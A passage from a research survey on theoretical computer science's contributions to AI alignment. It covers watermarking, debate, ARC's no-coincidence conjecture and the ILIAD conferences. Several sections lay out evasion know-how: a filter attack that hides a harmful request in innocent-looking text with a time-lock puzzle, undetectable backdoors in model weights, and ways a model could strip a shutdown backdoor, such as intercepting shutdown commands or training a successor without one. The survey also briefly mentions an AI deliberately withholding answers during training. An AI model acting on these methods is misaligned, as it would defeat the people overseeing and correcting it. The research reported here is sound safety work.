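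Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who became director of the institute in 2018, asked what cryptographic theory could contribute to AI safety. Cryptographers typically assume a clever, hostile opponent and prove what that opponent still can't do. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) credits her and Irving with inspiring participants to connect the two subjects. It also mentions that members of the public interrupted one talk to demand an end to all AI development.

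### Goldwasser's reply to Bengio

Three months after the workshop, Goldwasser and five co-authors disputed part of Bengio's proposal in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025). They studied filters, which are programs that screen the requests going into an AI model or the answers coming out. A company might want a filter when using a powerful model that it can't inspect or trust. The filter has to take less computation to run than the model, since otherwise the company might as well build a trustworthy model of that size instead. It also has to let innocent requests through.

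Ball and colleagues proved that no such filter can protect some models, if a standard kind of cryptographic puzzle is as hard as cryptographers believe. It is called a time-lock puzzle, and a person can set one quickly but nobody can solve it quickly. To make one, the attacker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. The solution is

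> r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. A solver who doesn't know p and q has to do the squarings one after another, as far as anyone knows. The attacker can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, let p = 7 and q = 11, so n = 77, and let r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who doesn't know the primes squares 2 ten times modulo 77 and gets 16. The attacker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. The saving is small here, but if t is a billion and n is 2,048 binary digits long, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications instead of a billion.

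The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. With some care, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
2. The attacker takes a small language model that writes innocent requests. Such a model chooses each word partly by chance, and the attacker uses the string of bits to make those choices. If a word should appear with probability 1/4, for instance, the attacker picks it when the next two bits are 00.
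3. The resulting request reads like any other innocent one, and the filter lets it through because it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.
4. The powerful model knows how the small one works, so it can recover the bits from the words. It solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful request and carries it out.

This result is about a model built to look for hidden messages. Ball and colleagues admit that it is contrived, but they say cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves stole over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network by using a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. Ball and colleagues also proved that even a much stronger filter fails if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model publishes an encryption key that the attacker can use.

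For their second result, Ball and colleagues assumed that whether an answer is harmful depends on what happens when someone acts on it, for example by carrying out a business plan that goes badly. They showed that a model's harmful answers can then look just like safe ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model does. In some cases, trying a plan may be the only way to find out whether it is harmful.

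Ball and colleagues concluded that a Scientist AI could not reliably guard a more powerful agent. Bengio and his co-authors had already accepted that the guard would need to be as intelligent as the agent, but Ball and colleagues asked why anyone would then use the agent at all. Bengio's lecture abstract suggests one answer, that other people may build dangerous agents anyway. These theorems show only that some models defeat every filter, not that a filter would fail on the models companies build, but they do give a good reason not to rely on filters alone.

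Organisers hope for exchanges like this one, in which a machine learning researcher made a proposal and a cryptographer who spoke two days later helped to find its limits. But Bengio's paper on Scientist AI had been public since February, so Goldwasser could have read it without attending his lecture. The acknowledgements don't credit the workshop or the special year, though they do mention the Simons Foundation, which supports co-author Omer Reingold through separate grants. Anyone who searched papers for "Simons" to measure the institute's influence would therefore count this one because of Reingold's grants.

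### What visitors wrote together

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a different subject, is better evidence of a collaboration at the institute. Its five authors acknowledge that they began the project while four of them were visiting. The four came from the University of California San Diego, the University of Pennsylvania, Harvard and MIT, and one, Enric Boix-Adserà, was a research fellow of the special year. They may have known one another already, but the institute at least put them in the same place when they started.

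They asked whether a language model does better by reasoning once at length or by making many short attempts and combining the answers. In their test, the model is given a maze-like network of points in which a starting point connects to exactly one of two targets, and it has to say which. To analyse this mathematically, they assumed a reasoner that can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time.

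Suppose the network consists of two separate paths, each with L steps. A reasoner that makes L − 1 lookups (99 if L is 100) can always find the answer, but one that makes (L − 2)/2 or fewer (49 if L is 100) is right exactly half the time, no better than guessing. When Mirtaheri and colleagues tested existing reasoning models on such networks, a majority vote among many attempts didn't help until each attempt was long enough.

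They then trained small models on networks with forks and dead ends. In the hardest case, random guessing would follow the shortest route to the target about once in 768 attempts. A model trained on examples of shortest routes couldn't predict far enough ahead to choose the right branch, so it did no better than guessing and found no valid route in the tests. A model that had learned to explore and backtrack succeeded every time, although its reasoning was longer.

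This result answers a question that both theorists and engineers care about, but it isn't about alignment. Neither is the other paper that acknowledges the institute, in which Yuchen Li, Andrej Risteski and others studied how a program that checks a language model's output can help the model generate text. Nobody seems to have searched all the papers that visitors wrote, so some may be about alignment. The institute does not appear to publish figures on how many collaborations began during these programs.

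### Did anyone move into alignment?

The theorists who look most like converts were already interested in the subject before the program began, though it may have encouraged them. OpenAI had recruited Aaronson a year before he spoke at the 2023 workshop. Goldwasser had co-written a 2022 paper on hiding undetectable backdoors in machine learning models. Barak helped to organise the special year, so it would be odd to count him as a newcomer.

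The students are a more promising group to follow. IVADO paid for 32 professors and students to attend the April workshop, at a cost of 96,000 Canadian dollars if each received a full grant. IVADO's report praises the "spirit of collaboration" and describes the themes participants found important, but it doesn't name any project they began. IVADO presumably knows who attended, so it could still ask them whether they began any.

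IVADO did continue, announcing in the same report a semester for autumn 2025 on the abilities and safety of autonomous AI agents. Agents had been a prominent subject in April, when speakers discussed how models negotiate, compete and behave in the real world. But Bengio had been worried about agents before the workshop, and he and Reddy were already at IVADO, so the new semester is better evidence of their continuing interest than of the workshop's effect on the visitors.

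### The value of a long stay

A long stay should help people collaborate more than a two-day workshop can, because they need time to discover that they have something to work on together. *Research Highlights*, a collection of stories from mathematics institutes, describes how Lisa Traynor and Hiro Lee Tanaka attended the same semester program at another institute in Berkeley but worked at different edges of its subject. They began walking the nearby trails at lunchtime, and the walks led to a joint research project. This is a single success story chosen by people who run such institutes, but *Let Me Think!* suggests that something similar can happen among people who study language models.

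Residents are also more likely than one-week visitors to come back and help choose the next program's subjects. Surbhi Goel of the University of Pennsylvania, one of the organisers of the special year, had earlier held a research fellowship at the institute.

On a sceptical view, the theorists kept their own questions and found new examples to apply them to. Watermarking is close to cryptography, and Mirtaheri and colleagues used the theory of computation to study reasoning. Goldwasser and her co-authors addressed alignment directly, but with puzzles that cryptographers invented in the 1990s. Keeping the old questions is a problem only if it draws people away from the ones that matter for alignment. The old questions seem to have been useful in the paper on filters, because a cryptographer could see a weakness that others might have missed.

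Aaronson, who spoke at both the 2023 and 2024 workshops, was still looking for suitable problems at the end of 2025. He wanted his group in Texas to be "a sort of theory consulting shop" to which alignment researchers would bring problems. This arrangement would suit a long program, because the researchers could explain a problem in the first month, hear why it was badly posed, and return with a better version.

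The special year was not set up to do this. The institute gave theorists months together and a full week on safety, but that week came in the middle of April and the semester ended in May. Most of the alignment staff on the program spoke that week, so a visiting theorist who became interested in Irving's or Hilton's problem had only a few weeks left in Berkeley to work on it. The eight main organisers listed by IVADO came from universities, the institute and the chip company Nvidia, and none came from an organisation devoted to alignment.

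Some theorists have since made the case for this work at their own conferences. *Workshop at STOC 2026 / TheoryFest 2026*, held in June 2026 at one of the field's main conferences, argued that theory has "a key role to play" in making AI trustworthy. Its subjects included recognising AI-generated content, aligning models with people's differing preferences, and ensuring safety. The workshop's page is on the website of Noah Golowich, who with Ankur Moitra developed the edit-resistant watermark from the autumn 2024 workshop. He had that result before the 2024 workshop, so his continued interest is only weak evidence that the Simons program changed his direction.

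## The alignment problems theoretical computer scientists took up

Most theorists at the Simons Institute's programs kept to questions they already had, but a few, there and elsewhere, have taken up questions that came from alignment or might help with it. They have asked how to watermark a model's text, whether someone can hide a secret command inside a model, how a weak judge can get the truth from two stronger debaters, and whether every surprising fact about a neural network has a short explanation. Each question now has an exact version, which a theorist needs in order to start, but these versions leave out much of what worries people about advanced AI. Jobs, grants and friendships seem to have done more than meetings to bring theorists to these questions.

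### Marking a model's text

When OpenAI's alignment team recruited Aaronson in 2022, it was most excited about debate, but his best-known work in the field is the watermark he designed soon after he arrived, before ChatGPT's release. He wanted the watermark to let someone with a secret key say with more than 99.9% confidence that a text came from the model, without making the text worse.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network gives every possible token a probability, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson changed only the picking. A function that uses the secret key and the preceding tokens gives each candidate a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. If p is a token's probability, the software picks the token with the highest value of

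> r^(1/p)

Suppose the next token is "mat" with probability 3/4 or "sofa" with probability 1/4. The software raises the number for "mat" to the power 4/3 and the number for "sofa" to the power 4.

| r for "mat" | r for "sofa" | Score of "mat" | Score of "sofa" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.41 | mat |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.66 | sofa |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.24 | sofa |

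"Sofa" usually needs a high number to win because the fourth power shrinks it, but in the long run it wins exactly a quarter of the time. The probability density of "sofa" scoring x is ¼x^(−3/4), and the chance that "mat" scores less than x is x^(3/4). Their product is always ¼, so integrating it from x = 0 to x = 1 gives ¼. A similar calculation works for any number of tokens. Readers without the key therefore see each word as often as they would have without the watermark, and the quality of the writing is the same.

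Someone with the key can recompute r for every token in a document. The average is about 0.5 in text from another source and higher in watermarked text, because a token with a high r is more likely to be chosen. With the probabilities in the example, the watermarked average is about 0.63. Ordinary text would reach that average over 100 such choices less than once in 100,000 times.

The method works only when the model has a choice of words. A reader of Aaronson's blog remarked that award speeches all sound alike whoever writes them, and Aaronson agreed that a text with only one good version has no room for a watermark. Users can also remove the watermark, for example by asking for an essay in French and putting it through a translation program. Several theorists, including Boaz Barak and Sam Gunn, are working on stronger watermarks. Aaronson would like a watermark in the ideas of a text,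 so that it survives translation and paraphrase, but he doesn't know how to define one.

The job at OpenAI led to this work, but the company never used the watermark, partly because it feared that customers would dislike the idea and leave. Google DeepMind uses a very similar watermark in its Gemini models but gives few people access to the detector.

A watermark also does little against a superintelligence that has escaped human control, because the software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, and whoever runs the model can replace that software. A watermark can help people recognise an AI that is pretending to be a person, as long as the company running it wants them to. Aaronson thinks that is valuable enough. Another reader suggested certifying human work instead. He replied that this would be even harder, because a certificate gives AI developers one more thing to imitate.

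### Commands hidden in the weights

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. A careless attacker might add code that checks for a password, and anyone who read the code would find it. A more careful attacker would store only a scrambled version, so that readers could see that there was a password but not what it was. If the backdoor is undetectable, they can't tell that there is a password at all. More exactly, no efficient algorithm that examines the model's weights can distinguish the model from one without a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing.

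Goldwasser and her co-authors argued in 2022 that attackers can plant such backdoors in certain kinds of model, assuming that some well-studied problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In one of these problems, called planted clique, someone links points at random, then secretly chooses a group of them and links every pair in the group. The task is to find the group.

If Goldwasser and her co-authors are right, a company can't always make sure that a model is safe by inspecting its weights. Aaronson says that Gunn and two other theorists, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa, have since pointed out technical problems with the paper. He doesn't describe the problems, but he thinks sorting them out will take more work, so for now the claim is plausible but unsettled.

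Aaronson is also interested in backdoors that developers might plant for safety. Suppose a model shuts down whenever it receives the instruction "ROSEBUD456", and not even the model can find this instruction in its own weights. Its developers could use the instruction if the model became dangerous. But the model might be able to get rid of the backdoor without finding it. It could add a program that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a second AI with the same goals and no backdoor. Aaronson therefore asks what it would mean for a backdoor to be unremovable. He suggests that removing it should require the model to give up more of its abilities than it would accept losing, but nobody has turned this into a definition that could be used in a theorem.

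One commenter, Danylo Yakymenko, objected that work of this kind looks more like "AI coercion" than alignment. He would rather see research on training AI to be honest and sensible. He also thought that an AI capable of escaping human control could easily disable a backdoor. Aaronson compared a shutdown command to the emergency controls of a nuclear reactor. He argued that everyone should want such a command, and that if one can't be built for a very capable AI, he would like to see a theorem explaining why.

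The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published its own paper on defending models against backdoors. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the main theoretical challenge in this area, which is to find a natural class of models that people can defend efficiently but can't learn efficiently. The models must be hard to learn because a defender who can learn what a model does from examples can train a clean copy and use that instead.

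Goldwasser was already a leading cryptographer when she began studying backdoors, and no alignment meeting seems to have prompted the 2022 paper. It came out three years before she spoke at the Simons Institute's safety workshop.

### Debates that a liar can win

In 2018 Irving and his colleagues proposed training two AI systems to debate each other, with a human judge rewarding the one that gives the most true and useful information. The idea resembles interactive proofs, which theorists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with much more. A famous theorem shows that the verifier can check the results of computations much too long for it to repeat.

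A small example shows how competition can help the judge. Suppose one debater claims that a calculation with about a million steps ends in 7, and the other denies it. The judge has time to check only one step. The first debater states the result halfway through. If the second debater accepts that result, the mistake must come later, and otherwise it comes earlier. They keep halving the remaining steps, and after 20 rounds they disagree about only one step, which the judge checks to find out who was wrong.

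This works if the honest debater always knows which half contains the mistake, but in many arguments she wouldn't. A dishonest debater could make an argument with 1,000 steps, one of them false, without either debater knowing which one. The honest debater may have other reasons to think the conclusion is wrong, but if she challenges a step at random, she has only one chance in 1,000 of finding the mistake. She could insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

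In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, rather than find a mistake. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it disputes, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check.

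In the example, the estimator can give every step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound, so the judge has no good reason to believe it. A prover that can't locate the mistake can't point to a badly wrong estimate.

Unfortunately, the estimator could give the same estimates when all 1,000 steps were true. The prover would have trouble objecting, because 99.9% is close to 100%. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore assume that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. A long chain of essential steps is not stable. Five independent pieces of evidence that are each right 90% of the time are much more stable. A majority of them will be right about 99.1% of the time, and reducing each one's reliability to 89.9% lowers that figure by only about 0.02 percentage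 points.

Under this assumption and some others, they prove that the prover's claims will be correct most of the time once neither AI can do better by changing its strategy. UK AISI acknowledges that the assumptions are demanding. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time, which UK AISI suspects is unavoidable. Most real arguments have at least one unstable part, such as how to interpret the question. The theorems treat these parts as known to everyone, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

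The theorems also guarantee nothing when the debaters can't answer a question correctly, and the debate could then produce any answer. This is a serious limitation because people would want to use debate for research advice and other questions where nobody knows in advance whether a reliable answer exists. UK AISI suggests looking for a weaker guarantee that the AI gives its honest best guess. Human judges cause another difficulty because many of them share the same biases, so judgments that seem independent may repeat the same mistake. An AI in training might also deliberately withhold its best answers so that its trainers can't reward them.

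The protocol came from people already working on debate. Irving and Piliouras spoke at the Simons Institute's safety workshop in April 2025, but Brown-Cohen had published an earlier debate protocol in 2023 and another paper with Irving in 2024. OpenAI had hoped Aaronson would work on debate, and at the end of 2025 he said he still hoped to do something exciting with it.

### Does every coincidence have a reason?

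The Alignment Research Center (ARC) based its best-known conjecture on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, mathematicians expect the digit 3 to make up 10% of the digits of π. If it made up 11%, they would look for a reason, because the difference would be far too large to be an accident. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's principle into a statement that someone might prove or refute.

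Aaronson describes a version for neural networks, which he credits to ARC's founder, Paul Christiano. A network takes 2n bits as input and produces n numbers. Let us call an input bad if all n numbers are negative, and think of a bad input as one that makes an AI do something catastrophic. The problem is to tell two cases apart:

- The network's weights are random.
- The network has no bad inputs at all.

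If n is 10, there are about a million inputs. In a network that behaves randomly, each input has one chance in 1,024 of being bad, so we would expect about 1,000 bad ones. The chance of having none is roughly 1 in 10^445. According to the conjecture, a network with no bad inputs must therefore have some special structure that a short explanation can describe.

The conjecture requires an efficient checking program that reads the network and a proposed explanation. If a network has no bad inputs, the program must accept some reasonably short explanation. For 99% of random networks, it must reject every explanation. The program is allowed to make mistakes about the remaining 1%. Without this allowance, ARC's version of the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

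ARC states its conjecture for reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. It tried two other versions first. In the first, the coincidence was that an ordinary circuit always outputs 1. But a random circuit of some common kinds nearly always gives the same output whatever the input, so this is no coincidence. The checking program could also test a few inputs and skip the explanation. The second version fixed only the testing problem. Reversible circuits seem to avoid both problems, though ARC would revise the conjecture again if someone found an uninteresting way to satisfy it.

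ARC thinks complexity theorists should find the conjecture compelling, and some have worked on it. The forum post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, a slightly weaker version implies much stronger ones. Aaronson likes the question but doubts that the conjecture is true. He suspects that when a network has no bad inputs, the reason will usually be impossible to identify. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it may lose confidence that neural networks have the kind of explanations it wants, and look for a new research direction.

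### When a random network behaves randomly

The network version makes sense only if random networks behave randomly, and many don't. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which ones do. The answer depends on the activation function, the rule each neuron uses to turn its input into an output. The function must not be a straight line through zero, and its average must be zero when its input follows a standard bell curve:

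> E[σ(z)] = 0

where σ is the activation function and z is the neuron's input.

The most common activation function, ReLU, fails this test. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so its outputs are never negative and their average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Subtracting this average from every output fixes the problem. Another common function, tanh, passes unchanged because its positive and negative outputs cancel.

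Dunbar and Aaronson's formula shows how the correlation between a network's responses to two inputs changes from layer to layer. The table starts with a correlation of 0.5.

| Further layers | ReLU | ReLU minus 1/√(2π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.23 |

With ordinary ReLU, the correlation approaches 1, so a deep random network treats nearly all inputs alike and may trivially have no bad inputs. With the shifted version, the correlation approaches 0 and the responses become almost independent. This generally requires the network to be exponentially wider than it is deep, which real networks are not.

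This result is only a preliminary step toward proving the conjecture, as Aaronson acknowledges. Even a proof of the conjecture would not give developers all they need, because a short explanation can exist even if no one can find it.

Christiano is one of Aaronson's former students, and Aaronson (2025) counts him among those who "later became superstars". Eric Neyman, who works on the conjecture at ARC, is a friend and collaborator. John Dunbar was an undergraduate at Aaronson's university. The paper acknowledges Aaronson's grant from Open Philanthropy, which supported the work, though he probably would have heard of the conjecture without it.

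### ARC's plan to predict a network without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations so that it can estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from ARC, gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10^18, so testers would need around 10^18 random inputs to see one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

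ARC's matching sampling principle is the belief that analysing a network's structure can always estimate its average output at least as well as testing it on random inputs. If testers average the results of N random inputs, their squared error will typically be the variance of the network's output divided by N. The principle says a method given the network's weights and an explanation of its structure can be at least as accurate in about the same time. The explanation can be as long as the list of weights, and people don't have to understand it. ARC requires it to help with a whole family of questions so that it can't simply contain the answer. ARC also requires the method to be "mechanistic", but Winer (2026) admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC can't yet define that word clearly, so the principle is less exact than the no-coincidence conjecture.

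The average output of a single ReLU neuron is easy to calculate. If its input follows a standard bell curve, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this kind of calculation to networks with several layers. Without running the network, they start with the bell curve of the inputs and work out how each layer changes the averages, the correlations and the departures from a bell curve.

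For networks of fixed depth and large width n, their best method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than random testing, provided that accuracy is high enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as random testing. It did even better with rare events. Using about as much computation as N random tests, it could sometimes estimate the probability of an event 100 times rarer than 1 in N with an error below 30%.

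These networks were untrained, with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. In practice, the method often takes longer to run than random testing, because ARC hasn't tried to make it efficient.

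Even a method that worked on trained networks wouldn't be enough. Winer lists "something to align to" among the things ARC still needs, meaning an exact mathematical function that scores how good a model's outputs are. Aaronson found the same thing missing when he considered interactive proofs.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says he thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network. ARC's plan requires both to be true. He estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. If the plan fails, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

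Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, whose ambitions were similar to ARC's, used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work. The team now gives priority to research that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with whether full understanding is possible, so they don't refute ARC's bet, but they suggest that fewer people will be working toward full understanding.

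### A conversation in New York and two weeks in Berkeley

ARC's problems are easy to share with academics. Winer suggests asking one researcher to extend the estimates to transformers, another to study an abstract computer, and a third to try a system from condensed matter physics. Each could use mathematics they already know. Winer, a physicist, has recruited at least one visitor in roughly this way.

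In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist describes meeting Winer at a workshop on AI and physics at the City University of New York. They found that they knew some of the same people and had spoken on the phone years before. Soon afterwards Winer gave a talk at Yale, and the two discussed physics, machine learning and philosophy over pizza. Winer then suggested that the physicist visit ARC.

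The physicist had followed alignment until about 2022 and then lost interest. ARC's earlier work had been hard to connect with experiments on real models. During two weeks in Berkeley, ARC's researchers offered small problems suited to someone trained in statistical physics, which the physicist found "astonishingly concrete". The physicist spent much of the day at a whiteboard arguing about combinatorics. ARC shares its building with 15 to 20 other safety organisations, so the physicist made a point of sitting at different tables during meals.

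Organisers of bridging workshops hope for outcomes like this, although the workshop in New York wasn't about alignment. The conversation there helped lead to the visit, as did the shared acquaintances, the talk at Yale and the dinner. It is too early to call the result a lasting collaboration. The physicist wrote the account right after the visit and hoped to keep thinking about the problems, but doesn't seem to have published anything on them yet. ARC usually asks candidates for research jobs to visit for ten weeks first, so both sides can judge the fit better than they could in two weeks.

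### What can theory do?

In a talk at the AI Security Institute's alignment conference in October 2025, Aaronson admitted that he has no systematic answer to this question. When he posted the text on his blog, some readers were more pessimistic than he was. One compared people trying to align a superhuman AI to chimpanzees trying to align humans, and asked whether it was a lost cause. Aaronson replied that MIRI had come to a similar conclusion and now campaigned to stop AI development until people understood it better. He said that he and his students, as theorists, would work on that understanding. If that failed, he wrote, "at least we'll go down having done some nice research".

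Another reader asked what would stop someone from training a model without any of these protections. Aaronson called this the "Fundamental Obvious Difficulty of AI Alignment", and no theorem can remove it. He hoped that the three or four companies with the most advanced models would agree to basic safety measures, or that legislators would require them to.

The most useful reply was about a problem Aaronson had learned from Neyman. Researchers might understand a trained network better if they knew everything that happened during its training. The problem is whether a summary of the training, not much longer than the network's own description, would always help as much. Aaronson had a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption, in which a suitable summary exists but computing it seems to require knowing two secret prime numbers. A quantum computer could find those primes, so he wanted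 an example that a quantum computer couldn't break. Geoffroy Couteau, who had read the blog for at least ten years without commenting, suggested one based on a method for computing with encrypted data. Aaronson liked the proposal but worried that it depended on someone knowing a key and keeping it secret, which is hard to imagine in real training.

Couteau was responding to the blog, so a survey of the conference's attendees would probably have missed him. The exchange shows that stating a problem clearly on a blog can draw contributions from researchers. His contribution was small, though, and there is no sign yet that it led him to work on alignment.

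Theorists also held a three-day workshop on some of these subjects at their STOC conference in June 2026. In STOC's *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* (2026), the organisers complained that recent progress in AI had largely ignored the foundations their field had developed. They pointed to practical tools that had come from cryptography, statistics, learning theory and social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. The workshop is good evidence that trustworthy AI has become a respectable subject for theorists, but weaker evidence of interest in alignment, because its description doesn't mention debate or AI that is more capable than people. There seem to be no public figures for attendance or later work.

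Aaronson has since announced a course in Texas on the theory of AI alignment. By then, AI systems were solving many of his field's open problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) discusses 372 papers of AI-generated results that OpenAI released in October, including a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly. A month later, an AI proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, as he reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

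No human or AI seems to have published a proof or refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture. But ARC already uses AI extensively in its research and is hiring someone to automate more of it. If AI can supply the proofs, theorists may help alignment most by finding the right statements to prove. An AI can't yet prove that a watermark survives paraphrasing or that a backdoor is unremovable, because nobody has precisely defined either property.

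## The ILIAD conferences and their proceedings, 2024 to 2026

ILIAD is a series of three conferences that brings mathematicians, physicists and alignment researchers to Berkeley for about a week each summer. Participants propose and lead many of the sessions. The organisers, including Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped run the 2023 summit on SLT, also wanted to give alignment theorists a place to publish papers that academics would take seriously. The proceedings of the second conference, ODYSSEY, include Dunbar and Aaronson's paper on random neural networks.

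### Five tracks and an open timetable

The first ILIAD ran from 28 August to 3 September 2024 and had about 120 attendees. Tickets were free, and the organisers offered help with travel and shared rooms to people who needed it. The announcement (ILIAD, 2024) gave the conference's goal as finding the "True Names" of alignment. Alignment researchers use this phrase for definitions exact enough to stay right even when a powerful system searches for loopholes. Time spent on a platform, for example, would not qualify as a definition of a user's benefit.

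The organisers planned five tracks:

| Track | Subject | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Watanabe's geometric theory of how models learn from data | Jesse Hoogland |
| Agent foundations | What it means to reason, want things and cooperate, studied with logic, decision theory and game theory | Daniel Herrmann |
| Causal incentives | Models of cause and effect that show what an AI system has reason to influence | Tom Everitt |
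| Computational mechanics | What a system has to remember about the past to predict the future | Paul Riechers |
| How It All Fits Together | Where the field has come from and where it is going | John Wentworth |

Computational mechanics was the most recent of these subjects to be applied to alignment, although the physicist James Crutchfield had pioneered it long before. If a source prints 0s and 1s at random but never prints two 1s in a row, an ideal predictor has to remember only the last digit. After a 1, the next digit must be 0, and after a 0 it could be either. A more complicated source requires the predictor to keep track of more. Developers train language models to predict text, so the theory suggests what a good model might be keeping track of internally.

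Participants filled the rest of the timetable themselves. The organisers chose an unconference because they believed it would best release everyone's "latent creative energies". They offered no evidence for this, and attendees at MIRI's 2016 colloquium had asked for more structure. But the organisers admitted that so much freedom can be scary, and anyone who didn't want to lead a session could follow a track.

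Because ILIAD was an unconference, the organisers made their selection when they admitted participants rather than when sessions were proposed. ILIAD had many more applicants than places, but anyone admitted could propose any session they liked.

### ODYSSEY and AENEID

ODYSSEY took place from 25 to 29 August 2025. In its announcement, ILIAD (2025) added debate and scalable oversight to the list of topics and promised a featured talk to authors whose papers passed a first round of peer review. The conference's homepage, copied in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, later described ODYSSEY as a "100+ person conference". The announcement had used the same phrase four months before the event, so it is weak evidence of actual attendance.

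The organisers planned for 150 to 200 people at the third meeting, AENEID, from 3 to 7 August 2026, according to ILIAD's *Announcing* (2026). There seems to be no public attendance figure or account of what people did there. The earlier date may have made it easier for professors to attend, since the first two meetings were in the last week of August, when many American universities start teaching.

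### Nine papers in eight months

A week of discussion at a conference does not give a young academic a publication. *Proceedings of ILIAD* explains that abstract and long-term alignment research did not fit well in academic journals, so much of it appeared on internet forums. The organisers believed that a conference followed by a journal had helped game theory and cybernetics to develop, and they decided to try the same approach for alignment. Several people warned them that it would be an enormous amount of work.

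The first issue of the proceedings contained nine papers and took more than eight months to produce. The organisers had assigned each author two random papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and it was hard to hold all the papers to one standard. However, the main uncertainty had been whether enough people would submit papers. Enough did, and the organisers thought the quality was good.

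For the second issue, they set a two-month target and posted submissions publicly so that anyone could send in a review. They offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, favourable or not. The reviewer who wrote a "reviewer abstract", a public guide to the paper's strengths and weaknesses for people deciding whether to read it, was offered another $100.

The Alignment Journal, a later project that grew out of the proceedings, gives the fullest account of how this went. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to continue the discussion after the conference. Each paper had about two and a half reviews at an average of $300 each, which with the abstract came to roughly $850 per paper. By April 2026, more than seven months after the conference, the organisers had not paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme. They also couldn't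 tell whether the money or the conference deadline had made the first reports prompt. They don't seem to have said whether they met the two-month target.

The reviewer abstracts were more clearly a success. Abram Demski, who first came to a MIRI workshop in 2013, wrote a paper about agents that can change how they make decisions. He studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Demski proved that in certain problems such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. Herrmann, who reviewed the paper, warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic". He thought Demski's more important contribution was an exact definition of a fair decision problem, one that penalises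 an agent only for its pattern of decisions.

In another paper, Aryeh Brill modelled how a network of limited size should divide its capacity between circuits that each serve one task and general circuits that help with every task but use more capacity. In his model, general ability appears abruptly once the network is large enough. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, called this the most important result but pointed out that Brill hadn't explained why so many general circuits appear at once.

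A physicist on a hiring committee who has never heard of updateless decision theory would learn far more from Herrmann's abstract than from the paper's acceptance. The candidate might not like having a public list of the paper's weaknesses attached to it. The organisers had expected disputes over this, but very few arose.

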